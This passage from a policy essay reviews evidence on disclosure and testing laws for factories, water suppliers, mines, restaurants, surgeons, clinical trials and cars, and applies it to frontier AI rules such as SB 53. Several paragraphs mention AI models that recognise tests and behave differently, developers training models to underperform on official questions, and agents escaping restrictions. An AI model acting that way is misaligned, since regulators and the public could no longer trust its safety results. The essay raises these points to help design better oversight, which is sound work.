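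Some of the reported drop may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors measured. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers, because figures that people guess or invent tend not to follow Benford's law. Under this law, which many natural collections of data follow, the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is about log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9.

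The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, didn't fit the expected pattern. That doesn't prove fraud, since a careless estimate can fail the test too, and a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources. The reports may have become more reliable since then. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) examines whether a major 2001 change in federal rules led plants to report lead differently.

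Hydraulic fracturing operators pump fluid underground to release oil or gas, and US states began at different times to require them to disclose their wells and the chemicals in the fluid. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon used this staggered timing in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Disclosure* (2023) to compare rivers and streams before and after the rules. Concentrations of salts typical of fracturing wastewater fell by 9% to 14%. Operators also had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals. The main threat to the conclusion that disclosure caused these changes is that a state worried enough to require it may have tightened its other drilling rules around the same time. Still, this is better evidence of cleaner conduct than the inventory's totals, because the water samples didn't come from the operators.

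### Violations in the drinking water

Water suppliers in the United States have to meet legal limits on about 90 contaminants. In 1996, Congress also required them to give customers an annual report listing the contaminants they detected and any limits they exceeded. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to each household, while smaller ones can use less direct methods. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered violations from 1998.

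*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compares water suppliers that had to mail the report with smaller ones that didn't, using data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. The mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Their later summary adds that the more serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%, and that large suppliers had previously broken the rules about once every two years. The comparison may be biased because large suppliers differ from small ones in many other ways, so something else that happened around 1998 could have helped the large ones more.

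The national follow-up is far bigger. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report, which meant those serving more than 500 people, with smaller ones that only had to provide it on request. Each pair had the same region, type of ownership and water source, and a similar record of health violations. They then compared how the two groups changed:

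| | Change in health violations per supplier per year after disclosure began |
|---|---|
| Had to publish | −0.023 |
| Only on request | about +0.016 |
| Difference | −0.039 |

Suppliers that had to publish averaged 0.119 violations a year, so a reduction of 0.039 is about 33%. Two-fifths of that reduction comes from the small suppliers getting worse, and this part counts as an effect of disclosure only if the larger suppliers would otherwise have got worse too. Baker and colleagues checked this assumption by repeating the analysis as if the rule had started in each year from 1994 to 1997. They found no effect in those years, which is reassuring.

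In another check, Baker and colleagues left out the 4,147 suppliers with at least 10,000 customers and adjusted for size in their usual way. The effect was no longer detectable, so larger suppliers may account for much of the result. The national data also don't clearly support the Massachusetts finding about mailing. In the main comparison, requiring suppliers to mail the report made no significant difference beyond requiring them to publish it. In a model that combined all the requirements, mailing helped a little and posting the report online didn't, but separate comparisons suggested the reverse.

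It isn't clear why the suppliers improved. Few customers could have punished them by drinking bottled water, because drinking accounts for a tiny share of the water a household buys. Bennear, Olmstead and Baker now think the most likely explanation is that managers improved their own procedures, because the effect in the national data didn't vary consistently with customers' income, race, education or politics. Bennear and Olmstead had originally thought that suppliers feared a political reaction. They had doubted that writing the reports taught suppliers anything, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. The improvement began in 1998, before any customer had received a report, so knowing that a violation would go into a public document may have been enough to prompt it.

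This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that a system card could improve a developer's conduct even if hardly anyone reads it. But the same managers could also have learned to avoid recorded violations without making the water cleaner. Suppose a rule lets at most 5% of a month's samples contain bacteria. A supplier with 3 bad samples out of 40 has failed, at 7.5%, but 25 more clean samples would lower the rate to 4.6%. *Sampling out* (2009) found evidence of this in Massachusetts, where the suppliers best placed to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. Suppliers would have had a significant number of additional violations if they had kept to the legal sampling requirements.

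Water suppliers can also make their lead results look better by taking extra samples or testing lower-risk homes. After the lead crisis in Flint, Michigan, the EPA discouraged practices such as sampling lower-risk homes, according to a UMass Amherst account of research on lead reports. Taking extra samples is much like retaking an AI test without limit, and choosing low-risk homes is like choosing easy questions. Baker and colleagues couldn't check for extra sampling nationally because the records are on paper. They did check whether suppliers were using more disinfectant, which kills bacteria but can leave chemicals that may cause cancer. Violations for those chemicals didn't rise, but they were rare to begin with, and several of the chemicals had no legal limit until 2002.

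### Publicity for what inspectors found

A mine-safety disclosure law had an effect even though it revealed nothing new. The mine-safety regulator had posted inspection results on its website since 2000. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include the safety records of their US mines in their financial reports. The required items listed in SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) include violations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths. If an inspector orders people out of a mine because of imminent danger, most of these companies must also file a special notice within four business days.

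Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. Their citation data cover 2,726 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second. Relative to the second group, citations per hour of inspection in the first fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The fall in injuries is about 0.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work. Coal mined per hour of work also fell by about 7%, which Christensen and colleagues estimate cost the companies 0.9% of revenue in extra labour. These figures come from the working paper; the study appeared in a journal in 2017.

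Congress passed the rule after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people, and anger over the disaster may have affected publicly traded companies more than private ones. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that also followed mining disasters but applied to every mine. Publicly traded and private companies had responded to that law in much the same way. Inspectors could also have become more lenient once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. But minor citations, which companies didn't have to report, fell too, and leniency can't explain the drop in injuries.

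Repeating old information in financial reports seems to have mattered because investors read those reports, and few had been checking the mine regulator's website. Before the rule, share prices barely moved in the five days after an imminent-danger order. After the rule, they fell by an average of 0.7%, although the difference is only weakly significant. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed a notice as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. California's frontier developers post their documents on their own websites, so a similar rule for AI could require a summary in the financial reports that investors already read.

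The workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), went further and publicized violations itself. From 2009 it followed a common policy of issuing a press release when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. That April, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and announced that the plant lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it needed fixed wiring. The local newspaper reported the fine the same day.

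Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably not much more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first got a press release. He found that after a release about one employer, other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. A 2017 draft reported 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, but gave the equivalent as "at least 40" inspections, so 210 is a rough estimate that depends heavily on the method.

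The comparison would fail if inspectors had deliberately set penalties just above or below the cutoff. OSHA never announced the cutoffs, which at least made it hard for employers to bargain for a penalty just below one. It is less clear that embarrassment caused the improvement, because a press release also reminds other managers that OSHA might inspect them. In the draft, though, workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, even if their own workers had no union. Johnson concludes that employers feared costly responses from workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, declining unions and struggling local newspapers could weaken the effect.

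### The same conditions in frontier AI

The successful laws have several features in common, and SB 53 has only some of them:

| Disclosure | Who produces the figures? | What do they show? | How often? | Is there a legal limit behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | The plant | Amount of each chemical | Every year | Not in the inventory |
| Fracturing | The operator | Wells and chemicals used | For each well | Not in the disclosure rule |
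| Drinking water | The supplier | Contaminants and violations | Every year | Yes |
| Mine safety | Mostly government inspectors | Violations, penalties and deaths | Every quarter, with urgent notices in between | Yes |
| Workplace press releases | Government inspectors | Violations and penalties | After an inspection with a large penalty | Yes |
| SB 53's public reports | The developer | Results of tests it chose | With each new or substantially modified model | Only the developer's own framework |

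A standard measure is the hardest of these features to reproduce for AI. A kilogram of lead was the same in 1999 as in 1989, whereas developers replace their tests as models become too capable for them. Baker and colleagues ended their water study at 2001 because new limits then changed what counted as a violation. A researcher studying SB 53 would face that problem with almost every new model, and would have far less data. About 7% of suppliers in the water study, or more than 3,000, had a health violation in a typical year. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and catastrophes should be too rare to show a trend. Researchers will probably have to study smaller failures, such as stolen weights or agents that escape their restrictions, and work out whether companies are having fewer of them or just reporting fewer.

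Repeated reporting is easier to arrange because frontier developers already release models often enough to produce regular reports. In the water study, the effect lasted for all four years of data, which suggests that suppliers had made permanent changes. A series of reports is much less useful if each one contains different tests. A rule could require developers to report results from the same few tests for every model, even after most models score near the top, so that readers can compare models.

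Disclosure also requires readers who can respond to it. AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave other workers. But they have less reason to use it than union members did, because they would mostly be protecting strangers and may own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. Investors are less likely to respond than they were in the case of mines. Those who own shares in a large technology company may overlook a bad safety report because the company's other businesses are much bigger, and a privately held company has no daily share price to fall.

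Regulators could act on the reports, but the yearly summaries of AI incidents that California will publish under SB 53 won't include the company names that made OSHA's press releases work. A summary saying that "one developer" lost control of an agent wouldn't embarrass any particular company. There are so few developers that every rival would hear about a named violation within hours, so a state press office could probably have a large effect at very little cost. The office would need a violation to announce, and it would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

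In the water, mining and OSHA cases, disclosure publicised breaches of a standard that the government had already prescribed, so readers didn't have to decide for themselves how much bacteria is too much. The comparison groups were under the same standards, so the studies measured what publicity added to a rule, not what it would have done alone. They do show that the rules alone had left a lot of room for improvement. Bennear and Olmstead conclude that mandatory disclosure complements existing pollution controls rather than replacing them. The fracturing study is the best evidence that disclosure can help without publicising breaches of a set limit, though operators were still subject to other environmental laws.

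The nearest equivalent to such a limit for American frontier developers is a promise in their own frameworks. Publicising a broken promise could work much like a mining citation. But unlike a water supplier, which can't change the limit on lead, a developer can avoid future violations by promising less.

A government could also prescribe specific precautions, which are simpler than test scores. The poultry plant's violations concerned guardrails and wiring, which an inspector can check without estimating the chance of an accident. Similar rules for AI might require a developer to log what its agents do, or to give outside evaluators access for a minimum period before release. An inspector could check either one and publish the result, even while researchers still disagree about which biology test to trust. These inspections would be much less useful if the rules required the wrong precautions,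 and people have had far less time to learn which precautions prevent accidents in AI than in factories.

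## Disclosure laws for restaurants, surgeons and clinical trials

The evidence that letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows reduced food poisoning looks much weaker than it once did. Two economists had linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, and for years the grades were the favourite example of a disclosure law that worked. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the leading critics of mandated disclosure, once cited the study as a case where simpler information helped. Researchers who try to measure the effect of an AI disclosure law could easily make the same mistakes as the two economists.

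### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Inspectors had scored the county's restaurants for years before customers could easily see the results. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted for grade cards. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card.

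Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, tax data on restaurants' revenue, and hospital admissions. They estimated these effects:

| | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of an A restaurant | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | −20% | −13% |

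Before hygiene grading began, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A under compulsory disclosure was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, while a C reduced revenue by about 1%.

That gave restaurants a reason to clean their kitchens, but also gave inspectors a reason to be lenient. Once the grades began, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were most likely ignoring a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They therefore turned to hospital records for evidence that didn't come from inspectors.

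In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses, which clean kitchens shouldn't affect, rose slightly in Los Angeles. This looked like strong evidence, but the county had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year, so one outbreak could noticeably change the total.

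Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the study's health result in 61% of the debates it identified.

### Why the health benefit weakened

Ho and his co-authors originally believed the result. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, they noticed that hospital admissions varied too much to reveal even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the original five years of hospital data back to 1983 and forward to 2009, and added official reports of illness.

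The longer record showed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases were falling before grading began, and they also fell in places without grades. Between 1997 and 1998, the reported salmonella rate dropped by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. The original study started in 1995, too late to include the peak, and compared Los Angeles with the whole state, including northern counties that the outbreak had not reached.

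Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect of these imaginary grades was a drop in admissions of about 25%, almost exactly what they estimated for the real grades in Los Angeles when they reran the analysis on their data.

The statistical model also had a flaw. The study was meant to measure how much more food-related illness fell in Los Angeles than elsewhere, and then subtract the same comparison for other digestive illnesses. If *F* is the change in food-related admissions and *D* the change in other digestive admissions, the effect of grading is:

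(*F* in Los Angeles − *F* elsewhere) − (*D* in Los Angeles − *D* elsewhere)

The changes below are in logarithms, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%. "Elsewhere" is the rest of Southern California.

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | What the original model assumed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related admissions | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive admissions | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

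The actual changes give an effect of about 0.01, or practically nothing. But the original model made both kinds of illness follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. The two −0.05s then cancel, which leaves −0.19 − 0.08 = −0.27, a fall of about 24%. (The paper's estimates, from unrounded figures, are 0.02 and −0.28.) In effect, the model compared the two kinds of illness only within Los Angeles.

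When the corrected model uses the whole state as the comparison, the estimated fall due to compulsory grades shrinks from 27% to 18%, which is still statistically significant. The estimate becomes indistinguishable from zero when the analysis also includes campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that the original study left out.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall was insignificant when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too.

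Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that an effect spreading from Los Angeles should have appeared there first, since inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants. But admissions fell at the same time across the region, and had been falling since 1994. Handan-Nader and Ho also quote Jin and Leslie as agreeing that the corrected model's results are "more trustworthy". The outbreak seems a much better explanation for the decline.

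The grades may still have improved health. With Southern California as the comparison, the margin of error includes a fall of up to about 18%, and in an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better designs couldn't detect even substantial effects. They didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades, but not that fewer people got sick.

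Evidence from other places is mixed too. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to take part in grading. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections there led to a grade online. If customers had assumed the worst about a missing grade, almost every restaurant should have posted one.

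How scores are presented can still matter a great deal. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by another 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

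### Report cards for heart surgeons

Surgeons can choose their patients, so a report card may change which patients they accept as well as the quality of their care. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Each state adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually learns more about that patient's condition than the state's database records.

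Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the records, but a surgeon can tell that 200 of them are severely ill. Of the severely ill, 10% die with surgery and 25% die without it. Of the other 800, 2% die with surgery.

| | Surgeon operates on everyone | Surgeon refuses the severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the other 800 | 16 | 16 |
| Deaths among the severely ill 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Death rate on the report card | 3.6% | 2.0% |
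| Total deaths | 36 | 66 |

The surgeon's published record improves by almost half, while the number of deaths nearly doubles. Anyone who studied only the patients who had the operation would conclude that the report card had saved lives.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, patients nearly always enter the first hospital they reach, so report cards shouldn't affect who is in this group. Bypass surgery, by contrast, is usually elective, which gives surgeons time to turn patients away.

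They first compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. If patients having bypass surgery in the two states were healthier beforehand than they used to be, relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients weren't, surgeons were probably avoiding the sickest. They then followed the whole group of heart attack patients to see what treatment they received, what it cost and how they fared.

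Surgeons did more bypass operations after the report cards began, but shifted them towards healthier patients. Patients also went to hospitals that suited their condition better. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

One survey that the paper cites supports this. In it, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said finding a surgeon for severely ill patients had become harder. Other surveys found little effect on decisions.

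Several studies of New York's records found the opposite, that care had improved dramatically. Some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated ones attracted more patients. But these studies counted only patients who had surgery, so healthier patients, rather than better surgery, could explain the improvement. The national study has weaknesses too. It assumes that the two states otherwise followed the same trends as the rest of the country, and it ended only about two years after Pennsylvania's first report card, which may have been too soon to see slower improvements in care.

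Public report cards may well have made surgeons both better and more selective about their patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) points to research that found both effects, and argues that surgeons have less incentive to select patients when the results stay private. This would be an argument for giving some AI test results only to a regulator, but privacy might also remove much of the pressure to improve.

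The surgery evidence suggests that an AI developer could select tests much as a surgeon selects patients, though that evidence doesn't cover AI companies. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, looks safe on seven of ten biology tests and dangerous on three. If its developer publishes only the seven, every published score is accurate, but readers will think the model is safer than the full results suggest. Easy tests would also help the weakest developers most. Dranove and colleagues suggest that poor surgeons can look almost as good as excellent ones if they treat only healthy patients. Poor safeguards could benefit in the same way if they are tested only against simple attacks.

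The heart attack study worked because surgeons couldn't choose who was in the comparison group. Similarly, if every AI developer had to report results on the same tests, developers couldn't choose which tests were used to compare them.

### The duty to report clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the organisations behind certain medical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. For ten years it was unclear which trials the law covered, until detailed rules took effect in 2017. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

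DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due by 16 September 2019:

| Status of results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Missing | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| Total | 4,209 | 100% |

The share of results reported on time stopped rising in mid-2018. Trials run by the US government had the lowest share, at 31.4%. Companies reported on time considerably more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Organisations with many trials did far better than those with few, probably because they have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. Frontier AI developers are also large enough to hire such staff. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which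 suggests that some of the missing results weren't simply an oversight.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine an offender more than $10,000 a day, so reporting a trial's results a year late could cost its sponsor over $3.6 million. DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had taken action, and blamed the poor compliance largely on the lack of enforcement. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The compliance figures cover only the first 20 months of the new rules, so compliance may have improved since.

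The researchers could count the 1,523 missing results only because sponsors had registered the trials. Without a register, a trial with no published results looks the same as one that never took place. DeVito and colleagues also set up a public website that tracks each sponsor's compliance, so that outsiders could pressure sponsors while regulators did not.

Registration also makes it harder for researchers to change which outcome they emphasise after seeing the results. A trial that measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researchers publish only that result, the drug looks effective. But if they registered a plan to measure survival after a year, and their paper emphasises blood pressure after a month, a reader can see the switch, but only by comparing the paper with the register.

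### Registering AI tests in advance

A register of AI safety tests would give outsiders the same two checks, and would fill some of the gaps in system cards. The developer would have to file its plans before running the test, in enough detail to rule out the easiest ways of improving the result afterwards. Heron's entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What Heron's developer files | What it helps to prevent |
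|---|---|---|
| Model | The version intended for release, with safeguards off | Testing a weaker version |
| Questions | 200 laboratory problems, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Substituting easier questions |
| Conditions | Search tools and ten attempts per question | Reducing the effort after an alarming early score |
| Scoring | Best attempt counts; cheating reported separately | Choosing the most flattering method |
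| Decision | Stronger safeguards if Heron scores above 45% | Raising the threshold later |

The digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one question changes the code, so the developer can later prove, without publishing the questions, that it used the original ones.

The timing of registration would be the hardest part to enforce. A medical trial needs patients, clinics and months of work, all of which leave traces. A developer can run an AI test in an afternoon, see the score, and then register the test as if it hadn't started. An outside body could prevent this by withholding the questions until the developer registers, though the developer could still practise on similar ones. Another option would be to require complete records of test runs and give inspectors access to them.

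The law would also need to define what counts as a test. Developers evaluate models constantly during training, and registering every run would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule might cover only tests that inform a decision about releasing a model or using it inside the company. It would have to include tests of models that the company later abandons, because an alarming result could be the reason. Red-teamers could register their goals, time and budget but not each step. Developers would need to be able to amend an entry when a test turns out to be faulty, with the original version and the date of the change kept on the record.

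A one-year deadline would be too late for AI, since newer models might already have replaced the one tested. Developers should have to report results before release or before important internal use. They could send dangerous details only to the regulator, while the public entry would show that the test exists and whether the developer has filed the result.

As disclosure theory predicts, registration could still discourage tests that might produce bad news, unless the law required a few core tests.

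### Missing results, simple grades and automatic penalties

Missing results mislead readers most when they are worse than the published ones. Suppose developers run 100 tests, half of them with alarming results, and publish 45 of the 50 reassuring results but only 20 of the 50 alarming ones. That is 65% of their results, about the same share as in the trials study, but a reader would think that 31% of the tests were alarming when 50% were. This is only an illustration, because the trials study didn't examine whether missing results were worse, but it suggests that a regulator should find out which results are missing before drawing conclusions from the rest.

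A simple grade attracts attention, as restaurant revenues show, but it makes small differences near the cutoff very valuable. An evaluator who can move a model from "high risk" to "moderate risk" by excusing one answer is in the same position as a restaurant inspector looking at a score of 89. Publishing the score and its margin of error next to the grade would make one point matter less. Few members of the public would understand the score, but a journalist or a rival company could notice if an unusual number of models landed just on the safe side of the cutoff.

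Experience with clinical trials shows that a large potential fine for unreported results achieves little if officials don't impose it. An AI law could instead bar developers from releasing a model until they have filed the results of every registered test, favorable or not. Software could check for missing results, so enforcement wouldn't depend on officials choosing to bring a case against a powerful company, though someone would still have to check that the results were true.

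## Required tests for cars, buildings and banks

Required tests have made some products much safer or cleaner, but test results have often improved more than real-world performance. Cars offer the best evidence, because researchers can compare test results with fuel use and deaths on the road. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars fell by 28%, but their emissions on the road fell by only about 15%.

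### Car emissions

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Until 2017 this pattern was the New European Driving Cycle, which simulated a gentle drive of about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. Using the same pattern for every car makes models comparable, but it also lets manufacturers prepare for that exact pattern.

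The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has long compared the official figures with emissions on the road. It calculates the gap as:

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) estimate in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more. With an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre, a car registered in 2001 would therefore have emitted about 125 grams on the road, and one registered in 2016 about 164.

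Some gap is unavoidable. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment all make a big difference. But people's driving can hardly have become a third more wasteful in 15 years, so most of the gap's growth probably came from manufacturers getting better at the test.

In 2017 the EU began phasing in a longer and faster test. Some cars registered in 2018 had official figures from the old test and others from the new one, which allows a fairly clean comparison. For that year, the ICCT found a gap between official and road emissions of 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. The new test was clearly more realistic, but the gap soon began to grow again. By 2022 official emissions had fallen by 7.3% but road emissions by only 2.3%.

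Those figures come from ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), which used fuel records that drivers of about 162,600 cars had entered on a German website. These drivers may not be typical. But new cars have had to carry fuel-use meters since 2021, and Díaz and colleagues had meter data for about 8 million of them. The meter data show a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The drivers' records show a gap of only 11% to 12% for the same years. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it grew in both sources.

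The new test is much less accurate for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine. In 2023 their emissions on the road were about five times the official value, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity far more than they do. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on the engine and nothing on the battery. If the test assumes 85% electric driving, the official figure is 22.5 grams. An owner who drives only 25% of the distance on electricity would actually emit 112.5 grams per kilometre, so the official figure would be too low by a factor of five even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly. EU rules call for a change to the assumption in 2027.

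Among cars with engines, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by 1%. Nearly all the real improvement came from battery electric cars, which produce no exhaust in official tests or on the road. The emission limits probably encouraged manufacturers to sell them, though subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped. The limits therefore had some success, but mostly with cars whose emissions manufacturers could not understate.

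### Who gains from a flattering result

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, call it gaming when a company improves the measured figure instead of the conduct behind it. They found large increases in the gaming of European carbon ratings for cars and simulated its effect on buyers. In most simulations, buyers gained on balance, even if they believed the gamed ratings.

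Suppose, to see how this can happen, that a manufacturer can meet a new limit honestly with parts that add €1,000 to a car's price and save the buyer €600 in fuel. It can instead game the test, which adds €200 to the price and saves no fuel. Compared with before the limit, the buyer loses €400 if the manufacturer complies honestly and €200 if it games the test. In the simulations, buyers' gain from lower prices was typically about ten times their loss from choosing the wrong car.

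The calculation leaves out the other people harmed by the extra emissions, whom the limit is meant to protect. The same conflict could arise with AI. A developer that trains its model to do badly on the official biology questions, instead of paying for good safeguards, can offer a cheaper model that refuses less often. Its customers would have little reason to complain, and an honest rival would be at a disadvantage. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that a strict policy roughly triples a company's gain from gaming when its rivals are honest.

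### Volkswagen and road tests

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official test conditions and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the scandal broke in 2015 after an ICCT analysis.

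The laboratory measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars correctly, but the cars' software recognised the test and behaved differently during it. A longer or more realistic test would not have helped if the software could recognise it too. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software behaved as it did for customers. An AI model that recognises a test creates the same problem, even if nobody programmed it to.

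The EU has since required new models to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides, with measuring equipment fixed to the car. Researchers measuring exhaust from the roadside have found much lower emissions from diesel cars that had to pass it. Carbon dioxide has no equivalent limit, though the ICCT asked for one in 2017. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes ICCT researcher Uwe Tietge, who said the gap had grown much less in the United States than in Europe because of independent road checks there. That is plausible, but the two regions also had different tests, cars and fuel taxes.

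### Crash tests and ratings

American law sets minimum crash standards, and manufacturers may not sell cars that fail them. The federal road-safety agency estimated in 2015 that car safety technologies had saved over 600,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimate includes equipment that companies fitted before the law required it, so it doesn't measure what crash tests achieved. It does suggest that requiring simple equipment can save many lives.

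The best evidence about crash tests concerns published ratings, which have no legal pass mark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It can't ban a car, but manufacturers want good ratings and the awards that depend on them. It can also make its tests harder without waiting for a legislature. By 2012, nearly every model did well in its front crash test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. IIHS then added a "small overlap" test, which imitates a car clipping a tree. The car travels at 40 mph and only 25% of its width hits the barrier. Such a crash largely misses the parts of a car that normally absorb the force.

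When the test began, about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023, nearly every car IIHS tested earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared drivers in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 to find out whether the improvement in ratings had made people safer. The comparison adjusted for the type and weight of the car and for the drivers' characteristics.

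| Rating | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor-rated car |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower |

The records didn't identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash, and the test's benefit in small overlap crashes could be larger than 12%. Earlier research had found that about a quarter of serious frontal crashes were small overlap crashes, at least among cars that did well in the older test. If the redesigns helped only in those crashes, a 12% fall in deaths overall would mean a fall of roughly half in small overlap crashes. But good-rated cars also tend to be newer, and other improvements may explain part of the difference. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme.

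The last step, from "acceptable" to "good", hardly changed the risk. If that result is right, a legal pass mark at "acceptable" would have achieved nearly all the benefit of one at "good" and excluded fewer cars. A regulator can set a pass mark this way only if it has accident records for products on both sides of the mark.

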